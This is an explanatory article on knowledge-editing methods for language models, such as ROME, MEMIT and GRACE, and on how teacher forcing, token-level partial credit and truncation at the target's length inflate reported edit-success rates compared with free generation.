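# Evaluation metrics that overstate how completely an edit overwrote a fact

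## What it means to edit a fact and how success is scored

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained language model without retraining the model. A typical edit alters a small part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. The edited model should give a new answer to one factual question and otherwise behave as before. Developers want this because models contain outdated and mistaken facts, and retraining is expensive.

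Published success rates are very high. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, one of the best-known editing methods, and reported success on 99.8% of edits on one benchmark and 100% on another. The two percentages use different definitions of success, and neither measures how often an edited model, answering by itself, gives the new fact and has lost the old one.

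### Facts, prompts and tokens

In the editing literature, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", the subject is Danielle Darrieux, the relation is mother tongue and the object is French. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. The example comes from CounterFact, a benchmark that Meng and colleagues built. The entry for Darrieux in *counterfact tracing*, a version of the benchmark's records on Hugging Face, pairs the true object, French, with a false one, English. A successful edit makes the model complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English".

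The edit prompt is the exact wording a method uses to make the edit. The original answer is the model's answer before the edit, whether or not it was true. The new answer, or target, is the answer the edit is meant to install.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. Writing is a loop: software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding the pick is always the most probable token, while under sampling it is a random draw weighted by the probabilities. For an answer y of several tokens after a prompt q, the probabilities multiply:

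P(y | q) = P(y₁ | q) × P(y₂ | q, y₁) × P(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edited model gives "English" a probability of 0.5 after the edit prompt and "French" 0.4. Greedy decoding always returns "English", so an evaluator who reads only the greedy output won't see that sampling would return "French" about four times in ten.

### How the methods make an edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) grew out of an experiment on where a model stores facts. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, 1,000 factual statements. They added noise to the subject's internal representation, which made the model much less likely to give the right answer, and then restored single internal states to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from states just before the output, the states with the largest effect were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject,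 and the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) there accounted for most of that effect.

ROME therefore treats one weight matrix in such a block as a lookup table that maps a "key" vector representing the subject to a "value" vector from which later layers extract facts. It computes the subject's key by averaging over several random lead-in texts, then searches for a value vector that makes the model predict the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that the key yields this value, while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible.

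The value vector is optimized to raise the probability of the new answer while keeping the model's general idea of the subject stable. The original answer isn't part of this objective. Because probabilities sum to 1, the original answer must become less likely on the edit prompt as the new answer's probability approaches 1, but this doesn't guarantee that it becomes less likely when the prompt is worded differently.

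MEMIT, from the same group, writes many facts in one go and spreads the change over several layers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, express MEMIT and many of its relatives as one optimisation problem, in which the method looks for the change Δ to a weight matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The sum over i covers the facts to edit, where kᵢ is the key for a subject and mᵢ is an internal state that leads to the new answer. The sum over j covers a sample of unrelated facts and penalises changes that affect them, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. AlphaEdit drops this penalty and instead confines Δ to the approximate null space of the unrelated facts, meaning the directions that barely affect them. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit form the locate-then-edit family.

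Other methods don't search for where a fact is stored. MEND trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to convert the gradient from a single example (the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights) into a compact weight change. RLEdit also uses a hypernetwork and is designed for long runs of successive edits. UltraEdit, also designed for long runs, computes its weight change in one step from the model's hidden states and gradients, without a hypernetwork. FT-M is a form of constrained fine-tuning that continues ordinary training on the new answer but limits which weights may change. FT+L, an older, related method that Meng and colleagues used as a baseline, keeps every weight in one layer within a small distance of its starting value.

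GRACE and WISE leave the pretrained weights alone and add a memory module for the new facts. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, therefore class them as extensions of the model. The weights that produced the original answer are still there, so the model's answer to a question depends on whether it uses the added memory. Liu and colleagues object that these memory modules keep growing and never remove the outdated information.

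### The benchmarks and their three scores

Two benchmarks dominate the field. One is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), which began as a question-answering dataset and was later adopted by editing researchers. Each record holds a question and its answer, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question. One record pairs "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", whose answer is 1958, with a question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. In the version Meng and colleagues used, the target answers are true, so a model may already give some of them before the edit.

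Meng and colleagues built CounterFact with false targets because earlier benchmarks often tested answers to which the model already gave a high probability, which makes editing look easier than it is. Each of its 21,919 records contains an edit prompt, two paraphrases and a set of "neighborhood" prompts about other subjects that share the true object. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its neighborhood prompts concern other organisations based in Ankara, such as the news channel TRT Haber, which the edited model should still place in Ankara.

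From these prompts researchers compute three scores, under names that vary from paper to paper:

- Efficacy, or reliability, is the share of edits that count as successful on the edit prompt.
- Generalization is the same share on paraphrases of the edit prompt.
- Locality, or specificity, is the share of prompts about other facts on which the model still gives the answer it should.

An editor can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. On zsRE, Meng and colleagues measured 92.3% efficacy for FT+L but only 47.2% on the rewordings. On CounterFact, plain fine-tuning of GPT-J reached 100% efficacy, but only 10.3% of the neighborhood prompts still passed because the edit had also affected nearly all the nearby facts. Locality matters to anyone using an edited model, but it measures damage to other facts, so even a perfect score is no evidence that the new answer is in place or that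 the original one is gone.

Nearly all such figures come from small, old models. Even in January 2026, Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, explaining that newer models may have been trained on the benchmark records. The percentages are a useful history of how scoring rules behave, but poor evidence of how well an edit would work in a current model.

### The parts of a score

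The meaning of "efficacy of 99%" depends on how efficacy was measured. Yang and colleagues divide an evaluation into four modules: the input, how the model generates its answer, where the evaluator cuts the answer off, and the metric. It helps to add a fifth part, what the evaluator compares the answer with, because this determines whether the score includes the original answer.

The prompt may be the edit prompt itself, a paraphrase, or a question inside a longer set of instructions. The answer may come from free generation (autoregressive decoding), in which the model writes each token from its own earlier output, or from teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens of the new answer and checks only the next one, so that a mistake on one token doesn't affect later ones. The answer may be cut off at the exact length of the target, which a real user would not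 know, or at a natural stopping point. The grade may be a fraction, a pass or fail, or the verdict of an LLM judge, a second language model that checks whether the answer is correct.

Free-generation benchmarks are a third type, alongside zsRE and CounterFact. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes two of them, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, which include questions whose answers follow from an edited fact. For example, MQuAKE pairs an edit to a person's citizenship with a question about the head of state of that person's country. Yang and colleagues built QAEdit from everyday question-answering datasets.

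| Part of the score | zsRE | CounterFact | Free-generation benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A question or its rewording | An unfinished sentence or one of two paraphrases | A question or unfinished sentence; QAEdit adds task instructions |
| Source of the answer | Teacher forcing: the model's top choice at each position of the target | None: the evaluator reads the probabilities of two given answers | The model's own text |
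| Cut-off | Length of the target | End of each given answer | A fixed number of tokens (MQuAKE, RippleEdits) or a natural stop (QAEdit) |
| Grade | Fraction of target tokens predicted correctly | Pass if the new answer is more probable | Pass if the text contains the target (MQuAKE, RippleEdits) or an LLM judge accepts it (QAEdit) |
| Compared with | The target | The true answer in the record | The target, with its aliases in MQuAKE and RippleEdits |

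The zsRE column does not follow the formula that Meng and colleagues printed. They define an edit as accurate when the new answer is the most probable of all possible answers, which suggests an all-or-nothing score. Pohl and colleagues report that, in practice, the evaluator checks each token of the target separately and averages the results. An answer with three of its four tokens right therefore scores 0.75, a fraction called the token match ratio. An average of 90% over many edits could mean that nine edits in ten succeeded completely, or that every edit got nine-tenths of its tokens right.

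Meng and colleagues define the efficacy score for CounterFact as the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true answer. An edit can meet this outranking criterion even if a third answer is more probable than both. They also report the average gap between the two probabilities, which they call efficacy magnitude.

When the new and original answers differ in length, the result can depend on how their token probabilities are combined. Liu and colleagues, describing the corresponding test for locality, mention both the product of the token probabilities and their average per token. Suppose the new answer has two tokens with probability 0.4 each, and the original has one token with probability 0.3. The original scores higher by the product, 0.3 to 0.16, but the new answer scores higher by the average, 0.4 to 0.3. The same model can therefore pass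 or fail depending on a choice that few readers of the headline figure would think to check.

The last row of the table also has a problem. CounterFact compares the new answer with the true one, which may not be what the model would have said before the edit. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the false object than to the true one in 22.2% of cases. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, 2,000 locality questions each from CounterFact and zsRE, and had another model judge the replies. The replies agreed with the benchmark's answers in 51% of cases for CounterFact and 33% for zsRE. Testing whether an edit removed the original answer therefore requires recording the model's own answer before the edit.

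A score also needs a baseline. Liu and colleagues measured 38.1% efficacy on zsRE for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any edit and 92.3% after MEMIT, so only the difference of 54.2 percentage points can be attributed to the method.

### Three claims that a score might support

The weakest claim is that the model favours the new answer when the evaluator supplies it. Teacher forcing and the outranking criterion both test this by checking the model's probabilities. The evaluator supplies the answer token by token in teacher forcing, and as one of two options under the outranking criterion. A pass shows either that the edit shifted the probabilities towards the new answer or that they already favoured it.

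Users also need the model to give the new answer unaided. Only free generation tests this directly, and the prompt matters as much as the decoding. On their project page, Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from repeating words by rote, because knowledge carries over from one context to another. In an example from their paper, they edited a model's attention weights to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model completed the edit prompt with "Rome", but when the prompt was "What is the Eiffel Tower?" it described a symbol of France.

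An evaluator needs separate evidence to show that the original answer is no longer available. This means checking its remaining probability and looking for it in repeated samples and under other wordings. zsRE scores and the free-generation scores in the table compare the output only with the target, so a model could pass them while the original answer is almost as probable as the target. CounterFact does use the original answer, but only to check that it is less probable than the target. When Meng and colleagues used FT+L to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the edited GPT-2 XL still mentioned Sega, the real developer, about half the time, even though FT+L's efficacy on CounterFact with that model was 99.1%.

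An edit can fail to install the new answer, fail to remove the original one, or both. It may install English reliably enough for everyday use but leave French easy to recover. It may also destroy the original answer without installing a usable new one. After 1,000 successive MEND edits, Yang and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b scored zero on both the edited questions and unrelated ones. Models in that state have very likely lost their original answers too, but the edits have not updated the facts.

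## Scoring the new answer with its correct tokens supplied

Teacher forcing began as a way of training language models. The model predicts each token of an existing text from the real earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. Editing researchers test edited models the same way, although a user who asks a question has no correct answer to supply.

### How the score works

Take an edit with prompt q and a target y of n tokens. The evaluator joins the prompt and the target into one text and runs the model over it once. A language model predicts the next token at every position of its input, so this single run yields n relevant predictions: one after the prompt, one after the prompt plus the first target token, and so on. The token match ratio is the fraction of these predictions that agree with the target:

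match(q, y) = (1/n) × Σₜ 1[ŷₜ = yₜ], with ŷₜ = argmaxᵥ P(v | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here t runs from 1 to n, ŷₜ is the model's top prediction at position t, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues call this measure teacher-forcing token accuracy and describe pooling tokens across the whole dataset, which gives long answers more weight than averaging answer by answer. They contrast it with sample accuracy, which counts an answer as wrong if any of its tokens is wrong.

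The target supplies the earlier tokens and also fixes the answer's length. The evaluator reads exactly n predictions, one per target token, and ignores whatever the model would have written next.

### A failed edit that scores 0.75

Liu and colleagues use the example question "Where does Watts Humphrey work?", where the edit is meant to change the answer from "Illinois Institute of Technology" to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Suppose the edit fails completely and, for simplicity, each word is one token.

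| Position | Target tokens already supplied | Model's top prediction | Target token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Illinois | Massachusetts | No |
| 2 | Massachusetts | Institute | Institute | Yes |
| 3 | Massachusetts Institute | of | of | Yes |
| 4 | Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology | Yes |

The score is 0.75. When the same model answers by itself, it writes "Illinois Institute of Technology", the original answer, so the user gets nothing from the edit. The unedited model would also have scored 0.75, because once "Massachusetts" is supplied, "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation whatever the question.

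Liu and colleagues measured how much credit a model can earn in this way by testing the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the locality questions from zsRE. Its predictions matched 38.5% of the tokens in the benchmark's answers but only 0.2% of the whole answers. They also sorted a sample of the questions by whether the model's own reply agreed with the benchmark. The token score was 40.6% where it agreed and 37.6% where it disagreed, so the score hardly depends on whether the model knows the fact.

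Whole-answer accuracy can mislead too, because it counts a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs from the benchmark's, such as "MIT" instead of the full name. On questions where the model's reply agreed with the benchmark, whole-answer accuracy was only 0.5%, because the model usually phrased the right answer differently. This matters less for an edited fact, since the edit trains the model on one exact wording, but it makes whole-answer accuracy a poor baseline for what the model knew before the edit.

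Subtracting the unedited model's score removes most, but perhaps not all, of the unearned credit. After Liu and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits, the token score on the zsRE locality questions rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, although none of the edits concerned those questions. The edits probably made the model favour the short, bare answers that zsRE uses. If so, some of the gain on the edited questions has the same cause.

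### When teacher forcing and free generation must agree

Teacher forcing can inflate the score of a failed edit, but it does not raise the score of an edit that gets every token right. The proof is short.

Let g₁, g₂, … be the tokens the model writes under greedy decoding from the prompt q. Assume the match ratio is 1, so every target token yₜ is the model's top prediction after the prompt and the correct earlier tokens.

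- The first greedy token is the model's top prediction after q, which is y₁ by assumption. So g₁ = y₁.
- Suppose the first t − 1 greedy tokens equal the first t − 1 target tokens. The model then has exactly the same text in front of it under both procedures, so its top prediction is the same, and gₜ = yₜ.

If each target token is the top prediction after the correct prefix, then by induction greedy decoding produces the whole target. The converse also holds. Apart from ties and rounding errors, the share of edits with every token right is therefore the same under teacher forcing and free generation, provided that the prompt is the same, decoding is greedy and the evaluator stops reading at the target's length. Liu and colleagues define sample accuracy both ways, once as every answer token ranking first at its position and once as the model generating the exact string.

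The inflation must therefore come from partial credit for failed edits, and this has a limit. A failed edit misses at least one token, so with a target of n tokens it scores at most 1 − 1/n. Let r be the average match ratio, s the share of edits that are completely right, and N the length of the longest target. Then

r ≤ s + (1 − s)(1 − 1/N), which gives s ≥ 1 − N(1 − r)

If the average match ratio is 96% and no target is longer than four tokens, at least 84% of the edits are completely right. With targets of up to ten tokens, that minimum falls to 60%. If every target is a single token, partial credit is impossible, so the match ratio is an ordinary pass rate.

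The proof covers only the first n tokens. A match ratio of 1 is no evidence that the model stops after the target, so a model that writes the target and then contradicts it still scores 1.

The proof also depends on greedy decoding. If each token of a four-token target is the top prediction with a probability of 0.5, greedy decoding returns the target every time, but sampling returns it only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The other 94% of samples may include the original answer.

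### Separating decoding, grading and stopping

Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the scoring procedure one at a time. They edited Llama-3-8b, a 2024 model, with five methods, using 3,000 random questions from QAEdit. Each edit was made on a fresh copy of the model. They used two prompts, the bare question and the question after a short instruction to answer it. Their comparisons overlap, so they can be arranged in a table where, for each prompt, every row changes one thing from the row above it.

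| Prompt | Decoding | Cut-off | Grade | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Teacher forcing | Target length | Match ratio | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Bare question | Free | Target length | Match ratio | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
| Bare question | Free | Target length | LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
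| Bare question | Free | Natural stop | LLM judge | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.046 |
| With instruction | Teacher forcing | Target length | Match ratio | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| With instruction | Free | Target length | Match ratio | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| With instruction | Free | Target length | LLM judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| With instruction | Free | Natural stop | LLM judge | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

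Replacing teacher forcing with free decoding made little difference to the strong methods' scores on the bare question. ROME fell from 0.985 to 0.967, and FT-M stayed at 1.000, as the proof requires. WISE fell further, from 0.908 to 0.765 on the bare question and from 0.838 to 0.592 with the instruction.

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that spread under free decoding, where a wrong token becomes part of the input and makes later tokens wrong too. Their example is the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", for which the target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". With the correct tokens supplied, the edited model predicts "Beyoncé", "Jean", "is", "Toby" and "Gad", which matches three of the five tokens and scores 0.6. Without them, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer".

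The proof shows that the same edits are completely correct under both procedures, so the whole difference between the two rows is partial credit that failed edits lose. WISE loses more than ROME because more of its edits failed.

Free decoding still allows some partial credit. In the Watts Humphrey example, the freely generated "Illinois Institute of Technology" scores 0.75 because it matches the target at three of four positions. An LLM judge that must choose between correct and incorrect would reject it. When Yang and colleagues replaced the match ratio with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ROME fell from 0.967 to 0.954 and MEMIT from 0.929 to 0.886 on the bare question. With the instruction, WISE fell from 0.592 to 0.482. None of the ten scores rose, even though a judge, unlike the match ratio, can accept a correct answer in different words.

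Scores fell most under natural stopping, where the model generates text until it produces a stop token such as a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker. On the bare question, ROME fell from 0.954 to 0.478, GRACE from 0.992 to 0.301 and FT-M from 1.000 to 0.202. With FT-M, the model wrote the new answer almost every time, but in about four cases out of five the judge rejected it because of the text that followed.

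Yang and colleagues give three examples of such text. One edited model, asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked about the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, gave the target, Mary Kom, and then continued with her boxing career. A third, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, answered that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

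The repeated Röntgen answer contains the new fact and nothing that conflicts with it, and a developer could trim the repetition with a simple rule, but the judge's instructions count repeated answers as incorrect. The April answer is worse because the extra words change its meaning. The scores don't separate these two kinds of fault. For ROME on the bare question, about 95% of the edited models began with an acceptable answer, and about 48% produced a reply that was acceptable as a whole. The 95% figure is the better guide to whether the edit installed the new answer, while the 48% figure is closer to what a user would get without any clean-up.

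The table also has no row for the unedited model, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem the edits caused. Some models run on after any short answer, even without an edit. Adding the instruction lowered nearly every score that used the target's length, but under natural stopping it raised FT-M from 0.202 to 0.528, ROME from 0.478 to 0.556, MEMIT from 0.461 to 0.529 and WISE from 0.046 to 0.108. Yang and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps the models stop but doesn't solve the problem. Part of the loss on the bare question therefore came from a prompt that gave the model little indication of how long its answer should be.

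### Is teacher forcing the most severe flaw?

In Yang and colleagues' results, averaged over the five methods, the bare-question score falls by 4.0 percentage points when the evaluator stops supplying the correct earlier tokens, by 2.5 when a judge replaces the match ratio, and by 60.9 when the model has to stop by itself. In their abstract, they call teacher forcing the most severe of the flaws they found, but these results don't support that if the term means only supplying the correct earlier tokens.

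With the instruction, the three drops are 19.2, 6.8 and 20.0 points, so decoding and stopping look about equally important. GRACE accounts for much of the first drop because its score falls from 0.412 to 0.036 when free decoding begins, leaving almost nothing for the later steps to remove. Without GRACE, the drops are 14.6, 7.7 and 25.0 points.

The match ratio requires an answer of the same length as the target, so Yang and colleagues could test natural stopping only with the judge, after the other two changes. A different order of steps might divide the total somewhat differently, but it is unlikely to close a gap as wide as the one on the bare question.

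Yang and colleagues, however, use "teacher forcing" in a broader sense. They write that it leaks both the content and the length of the correct answer and implicitly controls the output length. If the fixed length counts as part of teacher forcing, then teacher forcing accounts for the largest drop and their claim holds. In their introduction, they name teacher forcing and truncation as the two main causes of overestimation.

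ROME loses 50.7 points between the first and last bare-question rows. Switching to free decoding while still cutting the answer at the target's length accounts for only 1.8 of those points. An evaluator who made only that change could truthfully report using autoregressive decoding and still overstate how often the edited model gives a usable reply.

### Scores for newer methods

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested three more recent editing methods on 1,000 facts from zsRE, applying the edits sequentially so that later edits built on earlier ones. They focused on a multiple-choice test of whether edits really change what a model believes, but they also scored every edited model with and without teacher forcing. The efficacy figures below are percentages for two 2024 models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

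| Method | Llama, with teacher forcing | Llama, without | Qwen, with teacher forcing | Qwen, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.74 | 18.10 | 41.92 | 13.15 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16 | 78.00 | 90.63 | 63.98 |
| RLEdit | 93.60 | 72.50 | 86.03 | 42.86 |
| UltraEdit | 89.88 | 58.50 | 74.20 | 23.29 |

Teacher forcing hid large differences between the methods. On Llama, the gap between AlphaEdit and UltraEdit is only 6 points with teacher forcing but almost 20 without it. On Qwen, the gap grows from 16 points to 41.

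The unedited model also scores lower without teacher forcing, so teacher forcing doesn't always exaggerate the improvement from an edit. AlphaEdit raised Llama's score by 50.4 points with teacher forcing and by 59.9 without it. But UltraEdit's gain on Qwen fell from 32.3 points with teacher forcing to 10.1 without it, so a method with a headline efficacy of 74% made the model produce the new answer in only about one extra case out of ten.

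On unrelated questions, the two procedures can show changes in opposite directions. After AlphaEdit, Qwen's score rose from 38.56% to 43.60% with teacher forcing but fell from 11.90% to 6.63% without it. After RLEdit, Llama's score likewise rose from 38.21% to 49.19% with teacher forcing but fell from 16.20% to 14.20% without it. These results fit the rise that Liu and colleagues saw after their MEMIT edits, and they are another reason to doubt that a higher token score means more knowledge.

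#### Does "exact match" mean an exact match?

Gu and colleagues call both measures "exact match". Their formula for efficacy, like the one Meng and colleagues printed, gives no partial credit. By the proof above, such a score should not change when the evaluator removes teacher forcing and keeps the prompt and cut-off the same, yet UltraEdit's score on Llama fell by 31 points.

The scores with teacher forcing can't be pass rates. If each of 1,000 edits either passes or fails, the percentage must be a multiple of 0.1. All twelve Llama scores without teacher forcing are, across efficacy, paraphrases and unrelated questions for the unedited model and the three methods. So are all twelve scores that Gu and colleagues obtained from an LLM judge. But eleven of the twelve scores with teacher forcing aren't, including 96.16, 89.88 and 45.74. They must be averages of fractions, almost certainly token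 match ratios. A reader who took the name literally would conclude that AlphaEdit had installed 96% of the facts word for word.

Partial credit may not account for the whole drop. AlphaEdit's score with teacher forcing on Llama is 3.84 points short of perfect, while 22% of its edits failed without teacher forcing. If partial credit were the only difference, the average failed edit would have missed 3.84/22, or 17%, of its tokens. But Gu and colleagues write that targets in most editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, and one wrong token is at least 25% of a target that short. Either AlphaEdit failed mainly on unusually long targets, or the test without teacher forcing also rejected some answers that began correctly, for instance because the model kept writing. For UltraEdit the same calculation gives 24%, so partial credit could explain almost all of its drop.

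The scores without teacher forcing are also flawed, because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this, and their judge accepted 34.0% of the unedited Llama's answers, compared with 18.10% under exact matching. Both figures are surprisingly high, since Gu and colleagues describe the questions as ones where the model's original answer differs from the target. They may have collected the original answers with a different prompt from the one in the test. Whatever the reason, 78.00% is not simply the share of facts that AlphaEdit changed.

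### How the practice spread, and the case for it

Near-perfect scores on zsRE predate ROME. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which introduced MEND, reported edit success of 0.98 for single edits to a small question-answering model. The score was 0.97 for five simultaneous edits and fell to 0.67 for 125. By the time Meng and colleagues published ROME, a new method had to score close to 100% to look competitive.

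Yang and colleagues found teacher forcing in the evaluation code of three later projects. ROME's script for zsRE attaches the target tokens to the prompt before running the model. IKE's code does the same after the worked examples that IKE puts in the prompt to convey new facts without changing any weights. EasyEdit, a toolkit that implements many editing methods behind one interface, also appends the target to the prompt. EasyEdit probably did the most to spread the practice, since researchers who use its evaluation code also adopt its scoring rule. Gu and colleagues cite the papers on AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit as examples of how common teacher forcing has become.

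Copying an existing score lets researchers compare a new method with published results. Teacher forcing also has practical advantages, most clearly speed. It needs one run of the model per answer, whereas free generation needs another step for every token. On a single graphics processor, Gu and colleagues found that scoring took 0.05 minutes with teacher forcing and 1.82 minutes without it, about 36 times as long. They estimate that an LLM judge would take 651 minutes to grade the answers one at a time, though they ran 100 requests in parallel.

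A researcher who tries hundreds of settings while developing a method has good reason to want the three-second test, but two minutes is acceptable for the final result in a paper. The objection to LLM judges is stronger because it goes beyond cost. Gu and colleagues warn that a judge's verdicts depend heavily on the wording of its instructions, and that comparing a target of a few tokens with an output of up to 512 introduces bias.

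Token match ratios also have the advantage of fluctuating less from sample to sample than pass-or-fail scores with the same average, because they can take values between 0 and 1. If X is the score of one edit and μ its mean, then X² ≤ X, so the variance of X is at most μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ), which is the variance of a pass-or-fail score. Token match ratios can therefore reveal small differences between methods with fewer test questions. The benefit is slight with 1,000 edits, because a pass rate of 78% then has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, far less than the 18 points that AlphaEdit loses on Llama without teacher forcing. Teacher forcing also avoids the randomness of sampling, but so does greedy free generation.

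An evaluator can avoid the inflation and keep the speed. The proof shows that a single teacher-forced run is enough to tell whether greedy decoding would produce the target's tokens, as long as the evaluator counts an edit as successful only when every token matches. To tell whether the model would also have stopped there, the evaluator checks whether its top prediction after the last target token is a stop token. This stricter test takes practically the same compute as the usual one and gives the same result as free generation with an exact match.

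This scoring would still reject a correct answer in different words. When an edit fails, it also can't show what the model generates instead, or whether that is the original answer. Finding this out requires having the model generate its own answer.

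## Letting the edited model answer freely

In a free-generation test, the edited model receives a question, writes an answer by building on its own earlier output, and stops by itself. Yang and colleagues built their main study around such a test to find out whether an edit makes a model correctly answer a question it previously got wrong. Their controlled comparisons separated the effects of decoding, grading and stopping.

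### How QAEdit tests an edit

QAEdit contains 19,249 questions from three existing datasets: 3,610 queries that people had typed into Google, from Natural Questions; 11,313 trivia questions from TriviaQA; and 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be difficult. These datasets hold only questions and answers, which isn't enough for editing methods, so Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the subject of each question and write a paraphrase. They also drew an unrelated question from zsRE for the locality test. One record pairs the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the target "Horacio Coppola" and the paraphrase "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?".

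They first asked each unedited model the questions and kept the ones it got wrong. That left 12,715 questions for Llama-2-7b-chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7b and 10,467 for Llama-3-8b. They then applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model.

The test prompt is the line "Please answer the question:", followed by the question and an empty space for the answer. The model generates a reply by greedy decoding until it stops naturally, and GPT-4o-mini judges the reply correct or incorrect. The methods made their edits with the question alone, so even this basic test checks whether the model still gives the new answer when the prompt changes slightly.

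### From 97% to 38%

On Llama-2-7b-chat, the six methods averaged 38.5% under free generation. When Yang and colleagues scored the same edits in the usual way, with teacher forcing, a cut-off at the target's length and the token match ratio, the average was 96.8%. The table gives selected results for all three benchmarks, with the usual score first and the free-generation score second, in percent.

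| Model | Method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | FT-M | 100.0 → 56.2 | 100.0 → 86.7 | 100.0 → 61.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | ROME | 96.4 → 74.1 | 99.6 → 83.6 | 95.5 → 58.5 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MEMIT | 95.0 → 68.5 | 99.7 → 79.7 | 92.9 → 55.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MEND | 96.7 → 28.8 | 99.7 → 47.8 | 94.2 → 33.3 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | WISE | 99.9 → 13.9 | 99.9 → 52.1 | 99.8 → 21.6 |
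| Llama-2-7b-chat | GRACE | 98.6 → 3.3 | 99.8 → 1.3 | 98.3 → 1.2 |
| Mistral-7b | MEND | 97.7 → 71.9 | 82.0 → 43.1 | 90.3 → 54.4 |
| Llama-3-8b | FT-M | 100.0 → 70.6 | 100.0 → 91.6 | 100.0 → 56.0 |
| Llama-3-8b | ROME | 99.6 → 82.0 | 99.9 → 87.7 | 98.7 → 69.1 |

Most of the fall also appears on the older benchmarks, so QAEdit's new questions aren't its main cause. Averaged over all 17 combinations of model and method, the usual procedure gave about 96% on every benchmark, while free generation gave 43.8% on zsRE, 55.7% on CounterFact and 38.9% on QAEdit, which is somewhat harder than the other two.

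The scores behind the 38.5% average also range widely, from 1.2% to 61.1%. Under the usual procedure, the six methods score within about seven points of each other on QAEdit, and GRACE and WISE both score higher than ROME. Under free generation, GRACE comes last by a wide margin. A researcher relying on the usual scores could reasonably have picked GRACE, even though it almost never works in this test.

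A method's free-generation score also varies between models. MEND scored 28.8% on zsRE with Llama-2-7b-chat and 71.9% with Mistral-7b, although its usual scores on the two models differ by only one point.

Free generation occasionally gives the higher score. On CounterFact's paraphrases with Llama-3-8b, ROME rose from 42.2% to 49.1%, MEMIT from 51.6% to 55.7% and FT-M from 58.8% to 61.3%. ROME and MEMIT also rose with Mistral-7b. These are the only five increases among the 102 comparisons that Yang and colleagues report for edit prompts and paraphrases. The usual procedure requires the target's first token immediately after the prompt, whereas a freely written answer can reach the target after a few other words, and a judge can accept a different wording. The instruction may also help, because CounterFact's paraphrases place an irrelevant sentence before the statement the model has to complete.

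A high score can also come from an edit that spreads too far. FT-M achieved the best result in the study, 91.6% with Llama-3-8b on CounterFact, but the same edited models scored only 13.8% on the locality questions. ROME scored 87.7% on the edited facts and 84.5% on the locality questions.

### A thousand edits in one model

Anyone who maintains a real model would make many edits to it, so Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another to a single copy of each model and tested every edit at the end. They used questions that all three models had got wrong before editing.

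FT-M scored highest, with 53.1% on Llama-2-7b-chat, 45.4% on Mistral-7b and 22.9% on Llama-3-8b. WISE scored 19.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat and less than 8% on the other two models. GRACE stayed at about 2%, and ROME, MEMIT and MEND scored between 0 and 0.2%.

The paper's text gives 9.3% as the average for all methods except FT-M, but its results yield that figure only when FT-M is included. FT-M averages 40.5%, and the other methods average about 2.8%.

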